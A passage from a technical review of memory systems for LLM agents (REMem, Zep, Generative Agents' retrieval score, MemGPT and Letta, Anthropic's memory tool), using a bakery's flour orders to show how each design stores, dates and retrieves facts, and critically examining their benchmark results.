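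A model answers questions by searching this graph with several tools. It can search by meaning or by matching words, and follow links from a gist it has found. Another tool finds facts by subject, predicate or object, and can sort them by date, skip the first few or count them. All of these searches accept date limits. For example, to find facts that overlap the period from $a$ to $b$, the model searches for those that start no later than $b$ and end no earlier than $a$. After each result, the model either searches again or answers. Shu and colleagues allowed three steps for simple recall and five for harder reasoning.

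### An ordering question, step by step

The instructions to the model include a worked example with codes in place of names: "Who held role R11 at organisation E57 immediately after E95?"

1. The model searches for the words "E95 was the R11 of E57". It finds a fact that runs from 15 January 2020 to 20 March 2022.
2. It searches for facts with the same role and organisation, starting from the date when E95 left. This turns up E0, who started on 21 March 2022.
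3. It answers E0.

Ordinary similarity search can handle the first step, but the second depends on a date that isn't known until the first is complete.

For the bakery, a counting question might be how many flour orders went to Mill A. The model could retrieve all facts in which the agent "ordered flour from" Mill A and have the tool count them. The count should be three, for 6, 13 and 20 March. But the tool matches predicates by exact name. If the extraction step wrote "bought flour from" for one of those weeks, the count would be two, and nothing in the result would indicate an error.

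The tools also cannot limit a search by the date a record was made. REMem can easily find what happened on 13 March, but a model would have to check the record times itself to work out what the agent believed that day.

### What the REMem results measure

Shu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to build the memory and answer the questions, and NV-Embed-v2 for the embeddings. They tested recall on LoCoMo and on REALTALK, which consists of real conversations. For reasoning they used Complex-TR, which asks about dated facts such as people's jobs and schools, and Test of Time. The full-context baseline gave the model the whole history to read. The table gives the percentage of answers that a model accepted as correct or, for Test of Time, that matched exactly:

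| Test | Questions | Full context | Embedding search | REMem, one search | REMem, several searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 1,986 | 76.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 76.2 |
| REALTALK | 728 | 65.1 | 59.5 | 65.3 | 63.7 |
| Complex-TR | 1,000 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 89.6 |
| Test of Time | 2,800 | 79.7 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 93.1 |

The paper's headline gains are 3.4 points on recollection and 13.4 on reasoning. The 13.4 is REMem's lead over full context on Test of Time. The paper doesn't specify which measure the 3.4 comes from, though it equals REMem's lead on LoCoMo over HippoRAG 2, another graph memory, in a word-overlap score. Against full context, even the better version of REMem gains less than one point in judged recall, well within the margin of error. But REMem uses fewer input tokens. On LoCoMo, it takes 9,000 per question with several searches and 900 with one, compared with about 26,000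 for full context.

REMem's large gain on Test of Time was measured on unusually clean material. Ding and colleagues explain that the benchmark uses synthetic graphs so that a model can't rely on facts it saw in training. Its statements are so formal that REMem extracted only facts and made no gists. The 93.1% therefore shows that repeated searches with date limits work well when the dates are right, but it is little evidence that REMem can get the right dates out of a conversation. The gain also varies by type of question. REMem scored 92.9% on putting events in order, against 46.3% for full context, but on counting events in a period it scored 71.4%, against 76.3%.

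On Complex-TR, Shu and colleagues raised embedding search from 80.4% to 88.3% by adding TISER, a prompt that guides the model through reasoning about a timeline. Embedding search with TISER came close to REMem's 89.6% without the work of building a graph. REMem with the same prompt reached 92.0%.

Gists matter more than facts to REMem's performance in conversation. Removing gists lowered its LoCoMo score from 76.2% to 48.9%, while removing facts lowered it only to 74.1%.

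### How Zep closes a fact

Zep stores messages unchanged as episodes and uses an open-source engine, Graphiti, to build a graph from them. For each new message, a model uses the previous four messages as context to identify the people and things mentioned, and matches them to those already in the graph. It then extracts facts as links, each between two of these people or things.

Zep stores four timestamps for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep created it and when Zep marked it as invalid. When a new fact arrives, a model checks whether it contradicts related facts. If it does, Zep sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date and keeps the old fact in the graph.

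On 17 March, the store contains the fact that the bakery buys from Mill A, valid from 3 March. That day it receives a new fact, that the bakery buys from Mill B, valid from 24 March. Zep gives the Mill A fact an end date of 24 March and marks it as invalidated on 17 March. A program that ignored all invalidated facts would then find no mill for the order of 20 March, so it has to select facts by the period in which they were true.

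Editing the old fact also complicates questions about past beliefs. After 17 March, the fact about Mill A's old price has an end date of 10 March. A search for facts that were true and in the store on 13 March would miss it, although the agent believed it at the time. To find it, the program would have to ignore end dates that Zep added after 13 March. The strict table avoids this problem because it adds a row without changing the earlier dates.

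*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time when it retrieves memories. Graphiti's *Introduction to Temporal Knowledge* does describe searches limited to a date, but a developer or agent has to supply the date.

Rasmussen and colleagues, who work at Zep, tested the company's memory system on LongMemEval, whose chat histories average 115,000 tokens. With GPT-4o, Zep scored 71.2%, compared with 60.2% when the model received the full history, and the time per answer fell from 28.9 to 2.6 seconds. Scores on questions that required reasoning about time rose from 45.1% to 62.4%. But scores on questions about something the assistant itself had said fell from 94.6% to 80.4%, which is worrying for an agent that must remember its own commitments.

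### What each design preserves

| | EverOS | REMem | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | Kept as source segments | Not part of the graph | Kept as episodes |
| Readable account of an event | Narrative | Gists | The original message |
| Dates | Time of the episode, and a period for each foresight | Event dates and record time | Valid and recorded times for each fact |
| After a contradiction | Keeps both, unless optional merging retires the older episode | Keeps both | Keeps both and closes the older fact |

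Keeping contradictory facts side by side avoids a wrong decision at the time of storage, but the model then has to sort them out whenever someone asks. Marking the older fact as ended makes the current answer easier to find, but the system may wrongly detect a contradiction and end a fact that is still true. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) finds the same split between APEX-MEM, which resolves changes when a question arrives, and MemStrata, which replaces facts by fixed rules in a bitemporal record. Preserving the history does not by itself show that an agent behaves well after such changes.

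Zep's dated facts are better for finding whom the bakery should order from now. A gist or narrative is a safer source for the 20 March order, because it keeps the mill, quantity and date in one sentence.

### How the timeline goes wrong

A memory system can record wrong dates if it dates a fact from the message that mentions it. When a message says in the present tense that Bob works at Acme, Zep dates the job from that message, although Bob may have worked there for years. An example in Graphiti's documentation makes the opposite mistake and dates a job too early. Alice announces on a podcast that she is joining Acme as its technology chief, and the example dates her job from the day of the recording. If a program dated the bakery's switch to Mill B from the message of 17 March, it would make the switch a week early and send the order of 20 March to the wrong mill.

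REMem makes a subtler error in Shu and colleagues' example about the footballer Lionel Messi. It gives several achievements from the 2002–03 season the date "2002-03". Other dates in the list use a year-month format, such as "2003-06" for June 2003, so a program would read the season as March 2002. A system can also answer wrongly even when its dates are correct. Among 100 of REMem's mistakes on Complex-TR, 42 involved the right people or organisations in the wrong period, and about 18 involved errors such as confusing before with after.

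Separate events can merge when they resemble each other. The bakery's three orders to Mill A differ only in their dates. Zep's published prompt for finding duplicates uses the test of whether two facts express the same information, with no mention of dates. A model could reasonably treat the three orders as one, which would make the order count wrong.

Participants disappear because a fact has room for only a subject and an object. One fact in the Messi example records that a cup final "was a victory over" Espanyol, but omits the winner. A program can also attach an event to the wrong person. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a family in which "mom" may mean a mother or a mother-in-law. They would have the program keep both candidates until other evidence settles which is meant, because a wrong link looks just like a correct one. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) concludes that many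 errors in graph memories now come from identifying people and things in the text, and fewer from searching the graph.

Facts can also lose their context. Another fact from the Messi passage records that he "took off" a plastic protector but omits the match. The corresponding gist includes that this happened in the cup final and that he then scored twice in ten minutes. Graphiti scored 52.5% on LoCoMo, 20 points below plain embedding search, and Shu and colleagues blame this kind of loss. However, Zep scored much higher on the same conversations in other tests.

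*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) found a similar weakness in 385 deliberately difficult cases. Graphiti scored at most 24% in any category it could attempt, while stores that kept the original text scored 82% to 100% in most categories. Graphiti returns rewritten facts, and many of the cases depend on the exact wording. Graphiti got only 1 of 40 compound-fact cases right, but the comparison store, Lethe, got none.

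A link from each fact to its source lets someone check a doubtful date. Zep's *Context Graph overview* warns that the link doesn't guarantee that the source or the fact is correct. Engram, a system that Ding and colleagues describe, saves complete episodes immediately and extracts dated facts from them in the background. Because the original messages are still available, a developer who finds that the model misread "next Friday" can correct the instructions and rebuild the timeline.

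## Choosing which memories to bring back: the generative agents design

By 8 April the bakery's store may hold thousands of dated records, and a program has to pick the few that the model will read before answering the owner. Many systems choose them with a scoring rule from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), the project that created the simulated townspeople that Sumers and colleagues classified.

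Park and colleagues built Smallville, a village of 25 characters in the style of the game The Sims. An agent using gpt-3.5-turbo ran each character, and a one-paragraph description supplied its first memories. The characters were meant to be believable, which meant seeming to make their own decisions. An ordering agent has to meet a stricter standard, because its account of a purchase must be correct about which mill received the order as well as plausible.

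### The memory stream

Each agent keeps a memory stream, a list of records in ordinary language. Each record has a description and the times it was created and last retrieved. Most records are observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty". The stream also holds reflections and plans, which the model writes.

Summarizing the whole stream to fit it in the prompt works badly. When the model had only a summary of what Isabella, a café worker, had experienced, it gave a vague answer about her passions that mentioned collaborations and cleanliness. With selected memories, it mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

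### Recency, importance and relevance

To select memories, the program gives each record $m$ three scores and adds them:

$$\text{score}(m) = \hat{r}(m) + \hat{\imath}(m) + \hat{s}(m).$$

Recency is $r = 0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record. Recency halves about every 138 game hours, or just under six days.

Importance, $\imath$, is a whole number from 1 to 10. The model assigns it when the program creates the record, following a prompt that gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as a 10. The model gave tidying a room a 2 and asking a crush out on a date an 8.

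Relevance, $s$, is the cosine similarity between the record's embedding and the embedding of the current situation or question. Each embedding is a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it equals 1 when they point the same way.

These quantities have different ranges, so the program rescales each one across all the candidate records. The hats in the formula stand for this step:

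$$\hat{x}(m) = \frac{x(m) - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}.$$

The best record on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The formula can weight the three measures differently, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The program then fills the available space in the prompt with the highest-scoring records.

### The score on 8 April

At 09:00 on 8 April the owner asks whom to order from now. Suppose the store contains only three records. The program last read the Mill A instruction on 20 March and the Mill B instruction on 27 March (no order went out on Good Friday, 3 April), and the owner has just said good morning. With invented but plausible ratings, the scores are:

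| Record | Hours since last read | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy from Mill A every Friday" | 456 | 0.102 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.00 + 0.83 + 1.00 | 1.83 |
| "Buy from Mill B from 24 March" | 288 | 0.236 | 7 | 0.74 | 0.15 + 1.00 + 0.89 | 2.04 |
| "Good morning" | 0 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |

The right instruction wins, but only because the program read it more recently and the model happened to rate it one point higher. If the program had last read both instructions 288 hours ago and both had an importance of 6, the old instruction would win by 2.00 to 1.89 because it is slightly closer to the question.

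The result can also change even if both instructions stay the same. If we return to the original figures and replace the greeting with a fresh remark about flour dust, with importance 1 and similarity 0.60, the range of similarities shrinks from 0.72 to 0.22. Rescaling then magnifies the small difference between the two instructions' similarity scores, and Mill A wins by 1.83 to 1.79.

The formula does not account for one record replacing another. Recency depends on the time since a record was last retrieved, relevance on how close the record is to the question, and importance on a rating the model gave when the record was new. None of them compares the content of one record with that of another. After the message of 17 March, the Mill A instruction still has an importance of 6, and its wording is as close to the question as before. Recency can even raise a replaced record's score, because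 each retrieval resets the time from which recency is measured.

If the prompt has room for both instructions and shows their dates, a capable model can work out which one applies. The danger is greatest when the prompt has room for only a few of many records and includes the old instruction but not the new one. A program can avoid this by retiring facts in the store when newer ones replace them.

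### Reflection

Park and colleagues found that agents struggled to draw conclusions when they had only observations to draw on. In one example, an agent playing a student named Klaus had to choose one acquaintance to spend an hour with. Using only observations, Klaus chose Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he saw often but only in passing. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

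The program starts a reflection when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150. In Smallville this happened two or three times a day. The steps are:

1. The model reads the 100 most recent records and proposes three general questions that they could answer.
2. The program retrieves records for each question, using the same score.
3. The model writes five insights and cites the records that support each one.
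4. The program adds the insights to the stream, with links to the cited records.

Later reflections can cite earlier ones, forming a tree with observations at the bottom. A person can follow the links to check a conclusion, but the conclusion stays in memory when circumstances change. After three Fridays, the bakery's agent might conclude that the bakery buys its flour from Mill A. When Mill A closes, the memory store then has two misleading records instead of one. The threshold for reflection also suits a busy village better than a bakery, because at ten events a week with an average importance of 3, the agent would reflect only once every five weeks. Many later systems do this kind of reflection in the background, between sessions.

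### Plans, and how to avoid eating lunch three times

Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1 pm. Each choice was reasonable for a student at that hour, so the mistake appears only when we look at them together.

Park and colleagues therefore have the model plan each day. The model reads summaries of the character and the previous day, then writes an outline of five to eight items. The program stores this outline in the memory stream, and the model divides the outline into hour-long blocks and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Each entry has a place, a start time and a duration. With a plan, Klaus has lunch at noon, works on his research paper at one and goes for a walk at three.

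When a character notices something new, the model decides whether to continue with the plan or react. If it reacts, it rewrites the plan from that moment on. The program chooses among plans, observations and reflections when it fills the prompt, so the prompt can include both a plan and the evidence that bears on it. The bakery's agent could avoid ordering twice if the program retrieves the plan entry "one order on 27 March, to Mill B". Retrieval by score doesn't guarantee that, so an ordinary program should also check the list of orders before a purchase.

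### The believability test

Park and colleagues ran the village for two game days and then interviewed the characters. The interviews covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections, with five questions on each. Each of 100 raters watched a replay of one character's life and ranked answers from five sources by how believable they were. TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live has used to rank players, turned the rankings into ratings:

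| Source of the answers | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| A crowd worker playing the character | 22.95 |
| No stored memories at all | 21.21 |

If the ratings used TrueSkill's default settings, the full design would win about 69% of comparisons with the version without reflections and about 93% of comparisons with the version without memories. Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the two lowest-rated conditions. The crowd workers' answers were a low standard for human performance, since four of the 25 sets failed a basic quality check and other workers redid them.

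The raters could look up everything in a character's memory stream, but they ranked answers by believability, and an invented detail that suits the character can make an answer more believable. The rankings therefore don't measure how often the agents remembered correctly.

The versions with parts removed also answered from memories that the full design had built up over the two days. The test therefore shows what an agent loses when the program withholds some of its records during an interview, but not how the agent would have spent those days without reflections or plans. Park and colleagues argue that the true differences are probably larger, since the weaker versions would have spent the two days differently. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare.

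The results support storing observations, reflections and plans, but none of the five conditions changed the scoring rule, so there is no evidence that recency, importance and relevance are the right factors or that 0.995 is a good decay rate. Over two days, recency falls only to 0.79 before rescaling, so the test also couldn't show how the rule performs after weeks.

*Generative Agents* reports an effect size of 8.16 standard deviations between the full design and the version with no memories. An ordinary effect size of this kind, Cohen's $d$, divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. Here the divisor comes from TrueSkill's $\sigma$, which measures uncertainty about a rating. With more raters, $\sigma$ would shrink and the effect size would grow, even if the answers stayed the same. The published ratings and uncertainties don't give 8.16 either:

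$$\frac{29.89 - 21.21}{\sqrt{(0.72^2 + 0.70^2)/2}} \approx 12.2.$$

The order of the conditions is well supported, but neither number describes how much better the answers were.

### The party invitation

A second evaluation tracked how news spread through the village. At the start, only Isabella's agent had a record of her plan for a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 characters knew about it, including Isabella. The number who knew about another character's campaign for mayor rose from one to eight. For each character who claimed to know, Park and colleagues found the conversation where they had heard the news. This check is stronger evidence of memory than the rankings because it compares answers with a record.

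Keeping the commitment was harder. Of the 12 characters invited, five came. Three of the others had conflicts, such as a painter who was busy with a show. The remaining four expressed interest when interviewed but hadn't planned to go that day. These four cases are the worrying ones for an agent that has to place a flour order, because the invitation was in memory but didn't lead to action.

### Missed memories and embellishments

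Rajiv, the painter, said he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard who was running. Tom remembered that he should discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the program had retrieved one of the relevant records and missed the other.

Agents also added details to true memories. Isabella's agent knew that Sam was running for mayor but added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Yuriko's agent said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, wrote *Wealth of Nations*, a fact about the economist that the model had learned in training. Complete inventions were rarer. Park and colleagues found six in 453 answers about whether one character knew another.

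The memory stream keeps every record, so deletion can't explain Rajiv's mistake. Other systems delete records as well as search them, and *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) points out that testing such a system as a whole doesn't separate the effects of deletion from those of a poor search.

### Tests of the scoring rule

Most retrieval-based memories still use this rule, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*. *AURA* (2026) uses a version of it that weights recency, importance and relevance at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and also keeps reflections and plans. *GATSim* (2025), a transport simulator, adds matching by keyword, place and time. Direct tests of the rule have been less encouraging.

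Hong and He (2025), in *Enhancing memory retrieval in generative agents through LLM-trained cross attention networks*, simulated a village of eight characters, also with gpt-3.5-turbo. They compared the rule with a small neural network trained to choose memories. A language model rated the network's choices 5.94 out of 10 on average and the rule's choices 5.05. This comparison favours the network, because similar ratings guided its training. In a fairer test, characters who had accepted an invitation to an event turned up 32.6% of the time with the network and 24.6% with the rule.

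*Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the rule to decide what a coding agent should keep in its prompt during a task. The comparison covers the 8 of 24 tasks on which every method finished. The agent repeated an identical tool call 0.75 times per task with the adapted rule and 1.125 times with a simpler method that kept the newest items, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The rule needed 285 extra model calls to rate importance, and its runs took longer than the simpler method's on all eight tasks, by 67 seconds on average. The study didn't measure whether the agents fixed the bugs, and eight tasks are too few to show that the methods perform equally well.

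Recency alone adds little in the largest of these tests. In *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 3,767 questions against two public collections of long histories. Embedding search alone placed 43.2% of the necessary records in its top 20 results, and adding recency raised this to 45.2%. In *Caching for the Future* (2026), removing decay from a memory system changed its accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, although a separate measure of generalisation fell from 10.8 to 1.9.

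The best rate of decay is also hard to predict. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) used decay for a related purpose, to weight feedback from earlier tasks when an agent chooses how to use its memory. On a set of household tasks, the agent succeeded 96.0% of the time with a decay factor of 0.998, 87.3% with 0.990, 90.0% with 0.980 and 88.7% with no decay. Designers therefore have little reason to expect Smallville's factor of 0.995 to suit a bakery.

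### Repairs to the three terms

Several later designs keep the combined score but change its parts. *MEMOIR* (2026) criticises the importance rating for never changing, and replaces it with a running statistic that the program updates as the agent uses its memories. That statistic could help the Mill B instruction after a few orders, but on 24 March it would still favour Mill A, which the agent had been using for three weeks.

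Other designs learn the weights. *Learn to Memorize* (2025) trains a function that adjusts them to the situation, and *Learning What to Remember* (2026) learns seven weights for a score that also determines what the program forgets. Better weights could make recency count more for questions about the present, but they couldn't show that one instruction replaces another unless some term in the score carried that information.

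Designers have also limited how much decay can lower a record's score. In the commercial memory service Mem0, the score can't decay below 0.3 times its original value, so an old record can still rank first if it matches well. *AgentIR* (2026) uses a recency bonus so small that it only breaks ties. Either choice would help the bakery's agent find the order of 20 March.

### Keyword search and repeated search

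The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) divides retrieval into four steps: deciding when to search, writing the query, searching, and filtering the results. In Smallville, the program searches at fixed points with a query built from the situation, then uses the score to choose which memories to return. Much of the later work changes the first two steps.

Embeddings match paraphrases well but can miss exact strings, so keyword search is a useful addition. If the owner asks about confirmation number A-5521, a search for that string finds the order immediately. BM25, a common keyword method, scores a record higher for containing the query's words, especially rare ones. Its scores have no upper limit, and *MEMTIER* (2026) found that they dominated the total when its program added them to the other terms without rescaling. AgentIR avoids this problem by combining each record's rank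 in the keyword search with its rank in the embedding search.

An agent can also run several searches and use each result to choose the next, as REMem's model does over its dated graph. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes an agent that searches its complete log with grep, a standard tool that returns the lines matching a pattern. The results appear in date order with the surrounding text. To answer the owner, such an agent might search for "flour", find the instruction of 3 March, then search for "Mill A" and find the message that the mill is closing. But it has to guess words that are in the log. The agent in *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) takes notes between searches. It is instructed to save anything that might matter, because it can't access earlier results after the next search.

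*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, using ten combinations of model and agent software. When the software put the results straight into the prompt, grep did better in all ten, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When it put them in a file for the agent to open, embedding search did better in five. The software mattered about as much as the search method. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in the researchers' own software, Chronos, and 76.7% in Claude Code.

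Two features of the setup limit what we can conclude about grep. Chronos had already added extracted dates to the records that both methods searched, so the hard part of building a timeline was done. Chronos also began every question with 15 results from an embedding search, even in the condition labelled grep only.

Repeated search can use a lot of tokens. In *LMEB* (2026), an agent using grep found relevant records in LoCoMo better than embedding search did, though it relied on a much larger model. It used an average of 80,300 tokens on simple questions and 208,600 on questions that combined several pieces of evidence. Shu and colleagues gave a model the whole conversation in about 26,000 tokens. Reading everything takes fewer tokens for a history of that size, but repeated search makes more sense once the log is too long to read.

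### Whether a record applies to the question

A record can match a question closely and still be the wrong one to use. Wang and colleagues call a record admissible if the agent may use it for the present request, and they separate this from relevance. For a record $m$ and a request $z$, which includes the person asking, the purpose and the time, they define

$$a_z(m) = n_z(m) \wedge g_z(m) \wedge \ell_z(m).$$

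$n$ indicates whether the record belongs to the right person or project, $g$ whether the rules permit its use, and $\ell$ whether its status suits the question. Each can be yes, no or unresolved. Any "no" makes the record inadmissible, three "yes" answers make it admissible, and any other combination leaves its admissibility unresolved.

Whether a record passes depends on the question. The Mill A instruction fails on $\ell$ when the owner asks whom to order from now, because a later instruction has replaced it. It passes when the owner asks why the 20 March order went to Mill A, and the answer depends on it.

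Adding recency did not reduce the share of inadmissible results. For questions where the search found at least 80% of the necessary records, about 19% of the results up to that point were inadmissible with embeddings alone, and about 20% with recency added. Limiting the search to the right person's records cut that share to about 12% and raised the proportion of necessary records in the top 20 from 43.2% to 53.3%. Answers from three models also became more accurate, by 5.3 to 6.8 percentage points, although some of that gain may come from finding more evidence.

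This filter wouldn't solve the bakery's problem, because both instructions come from the same owner. In the test, the share of results whose status didn't suit the question fell only slightly, from 1.9% to 1.7%.

Asking a model to judge admissibility from the text alone worked poorly. Wang and colleagues tried this on 72 cases and required that the model reject no more than 1% of the necessary records. Under that limit, GPT-5.6 Sol caught no inadmissible records, and no setting of Gemini 3.6 Flash met the limit.

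*What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) gives the model a narrower task: labeling each retrieved record with attributes such as its subject, its kind and whether it is still current. A fixed rule then decides which records the agent may use. When the labels are uncertain, the rule leaves out beliefs and unverified facts but keeps constraints and current preferences as supporting material. This default is sensible for a customer's allergy, but it could also keep the bakery's Mill A instruction in the prompt unless the memory store shows that the instruction ended on 24 March.

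## Managing a limited context: MemGPT and its successors

In Smallville, a program chose which memories the model would read. *MemGPT* (Packer, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gave much of that job to the model, which can call functions to save text outside the context window, search for it and bring it back.

MemGPT borrows its design from operating systems. A computer's main memory is fast but small, so the operating system moves blocks of data, called pages, between it and a larger, slower disk. This lets a program work with more data than main memory can hold. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to main memory, and external databases correspond to the disk.

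The comparison with virtual memory fails in one important respect, because nothing alerts a language model when a fact is missing from its prompt. When a program needs a page that isn't in main memory, the hardware detects this and the operating system fetches the page. A language model has to infer that storage may contain something useful, then search for it.

### The parts of MemGPT

In the revised version of 2024, Packer, Wooders and colleagues describe three parts inside the prompt and two stores outside it:

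| Part | Where | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Prompt | How to use the memory and its functions | The developer; read-only |
| Working context | Prompt | Key facts, in a block of fixed size | The model, through functions |
| Message queue | Prompt | A running summary of older messages, then recent messages and function results | The queue manager, an ordinary program |
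| Recall storage | Outside | All past messages | The queue manager |
| Archival storage | Outside | Any other text, such as notes or documents | The model, through functions, or a developer who loads documents |

The model runs when it receives an event, which can be a user message, a timer or a system warning. By default it makes one function call and then stops until the next event. To continue, it sets `request_heartbeat=true` in the call, which returns control to the model when the function finishes. This lets the model search, read the results, search again and then reply. Search results arrive a page at a time so that a long list can't overflow the context window.

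### When the window fills

The original GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens. As example settings, Packer and colleagues suggest a warning at 70% of the window, a flush at 100%, and the removal of half a window of messages. At their estimate of 50 tokens per message, this gives:

$$\text{warning: } 0.70 \times 8192 \approx 5734 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \text{removed at a flush: } \frac{0.50 \times 8192}{50} = \frac{4096}{50} \approx 82 \text{ messages}.$$

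The system instructions take about 1,000 tokens. If we ignore the working context, the first warning comes after about 95 messages, and the model has another 49 messages to save anything important. At the flush, the queue manager removes the oldest messages and has the model write a new summary from them and the old summary. The prompt is then half full, so the next warning comes after at most 33 new messages. It is safer to flush somewhat before 100%, because the model's reply also has to fit in the window.

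### One order, out of the window and back

The bakery's short messages would take months to fill this window, but text from the mills' ordering sites could fill it much sooner. Suppose that the first flush happens in early April. The record of the 20 March order would then travel as follows:

1. On 20 March the ordering site confirms 20 kg from Mill A. The queue manager adds the confirmation to the queue and copies it to recall storage.
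2. At 5,734 tokens the warning arrives. The model saves "Flour supplier: Mill B from 24 March" in the working context but saves nothing about the old order.
3. At 8,192 tokens the queue manager removes the confirmation along with other old messages. The new summary mentions weekly flour orders but no mill.
4. On 8 April the owner asks who supplied the order of 20 March, and whom to order from now. The working context answers the second question. For the first, the model searches recall storage for the order and sets the flag.
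5. The queue manager adds the confirmation to the end of the queue. The model runs again, reads it, and answers "Mill A" and "Mill B".

The model could skip the search in step 4 and answer both questions with Mill B, which is in the working context.

Editing the working context is also risky. In one of the paper's examples, a user reports a break-up and the model replaces "Boyfriend named James" with "Ex-boyfriend named James". A similar edit on 17 March would have shown the bakery's change of mills as already in effect when it wasn't, so the note needs a start date.

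### The deep memory retrieval test

Packer and colleagues tested recall on conversations between people who each played a fixed character. Each conversation had five sessions of about a dozen messages. A model wrote a question that only someone who knew the earlier sessions could answer, and another model judged the replies. The revised paper reports these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | With a summary only | With MemGPT |
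|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3 | 93.4 |

The large gains depend on a weak baseline. The models without MemGPT saw only a lossy summary of the five sessions, while MemGPT could search the full text. The test shows that search can recover details a summary leaves out. Because the complete conversations were already in recall storage, it doesn't show whether a model saves the right things.

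The conversations were also short enough for a model to read in full. Sixty messages of 50 tokens come to 3,000 tokens, which would fit even in the original GPT-4's context window. When Zep's developers later gave models the full conversations, GPT-4 Turbo scored 94.4%, one point more than MemGPT, and GPT-4o mini scored 98.0%.

The quality of the summary makes a large difference too. In the tests by Zep's developers, GPT-4 Turbo reached 78.6% with a separate summary of each session. In the first version of the MemGPT paper, Packer and colleagues reported 63.0% for GPT-4 with a summary of all five sessions, 79.2% with a summary of four sessions and the full text of the fifth, and 82.4% for MemGPT. MemGPT's lead over a summary alone was 19 points in that version and 60 in the second.

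A test with random codes is better evidence for chained function calls. It used 140 pairs of codes, and looking up one code could return another that the model had to look up in turn. Packer and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone never succeeded when the chain had three extra steps, while MemGPT with GPT-4 was unaffected by the length of the chain. With GPT-4 Turbo, MemGPT began to fail at two extra steps because the model stopped looking up codes too early.

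### From MemGPT to Letta's files

MemGPT's creators founded a company, Letta, which now uses "MemGPT" for the design and "Letta" for its software. In October 2025 Letta introduced a new agent loop without the heartbeat flag, since newer models are trained to make several tool calls in a row and decide when to stop. One drawback is that when an agent runs on a timer, like the bakery's, developers now have to explain in the prompt why it is running.

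Letta has also changed the stores. According to Letta's *MemFS*, all its agents now keep long-term memory in text files. The top-level files go into every prompt, as MemGPT's working context did. An index lists the rest, and the agent opens them when it needs them. These files have no embedding search by default, and the message history has a separate search. The software saves every edit in git, which keeps old versions of files, so if the agent overwrites Mill A with Mill B, the owner can still find the earlier text and the date of the change.

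*IFCMemoryBench* (2026) lists such file-based designs as a third type of memory, beside embedding stores and graphs. Letta argues that models use file tools well because these tools are common in their training data. In Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), an agent with GPT-4o mini scored 74.0% on LoCoMo by searching the conversations in a file, compared with the 68.5% that Mem0 had reported for its own best version. However, Letta's software had computed embeddings for the file and the agent had to begin with an embedding search, so this was not a test of plain files.

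In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), the agent groups and revises its own note files, while ordinary software preserves the source passages and checks the notes' references to them. The software can detect a broken reference, but it can't guarantee that a note is correct or complete.

Notes that load automatically take up some of the space they are supposed to save. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index in each session (Rijo, 2026, *Agent memory*). At MemGPT's estimate of five characters per token, 25 kilobytes is about 5,000 tokens, which is 61% of the original GPT-4's window but a much smaller share of a window with 100,000 tokens or more.

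### Anthropic's memory tool and context editing

Anthropic offers saving and evicting, which MemGPT combines, as separate features. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model can view, create, edit, insert text into, delete and rename files in one directory, and the developer's program carries out each request. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling the model to look in the directory before doing anything else and to "assume interruption", since the context might disappear at any moment. An agent that follows this instruction saves its progress throughout, whereas MemGPT's warning comes only when the window is 70% full.

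For projects that last several sessions, Anthropic recommends a progress log that the agent reads at the start of each session and updates before the session ends. Such a log would help protect the bakery from a duplicate order.

Context editing removes old tool results when the prompt approaches its limit, but keeps a record that each call took place. Anthropic recommends it for results that the agent can fetch again. The bakery's agent can check the flour stock again, but it may not be able to reopen a confirmation page, so it should save the confirmation number before the page is removed from the prompt.

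Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that context editing and the memory tool together improved performance by 39% on an internal test of multi-step search, while context editing alone improved it by 29%. If these are relative gains, adding the memory tool raised performance by about 8% over editing alone ($1.39/1.29 \approx 1.08$), so most of the benefit came from removing old material. Anthropic gives neither the baseline score nor the number of tasks. The test measured success at search, which is a different task from remembering a commitment for three weeks.

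In a separate 100-turn web search test, context editing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of context.

### Thirty hours on an island

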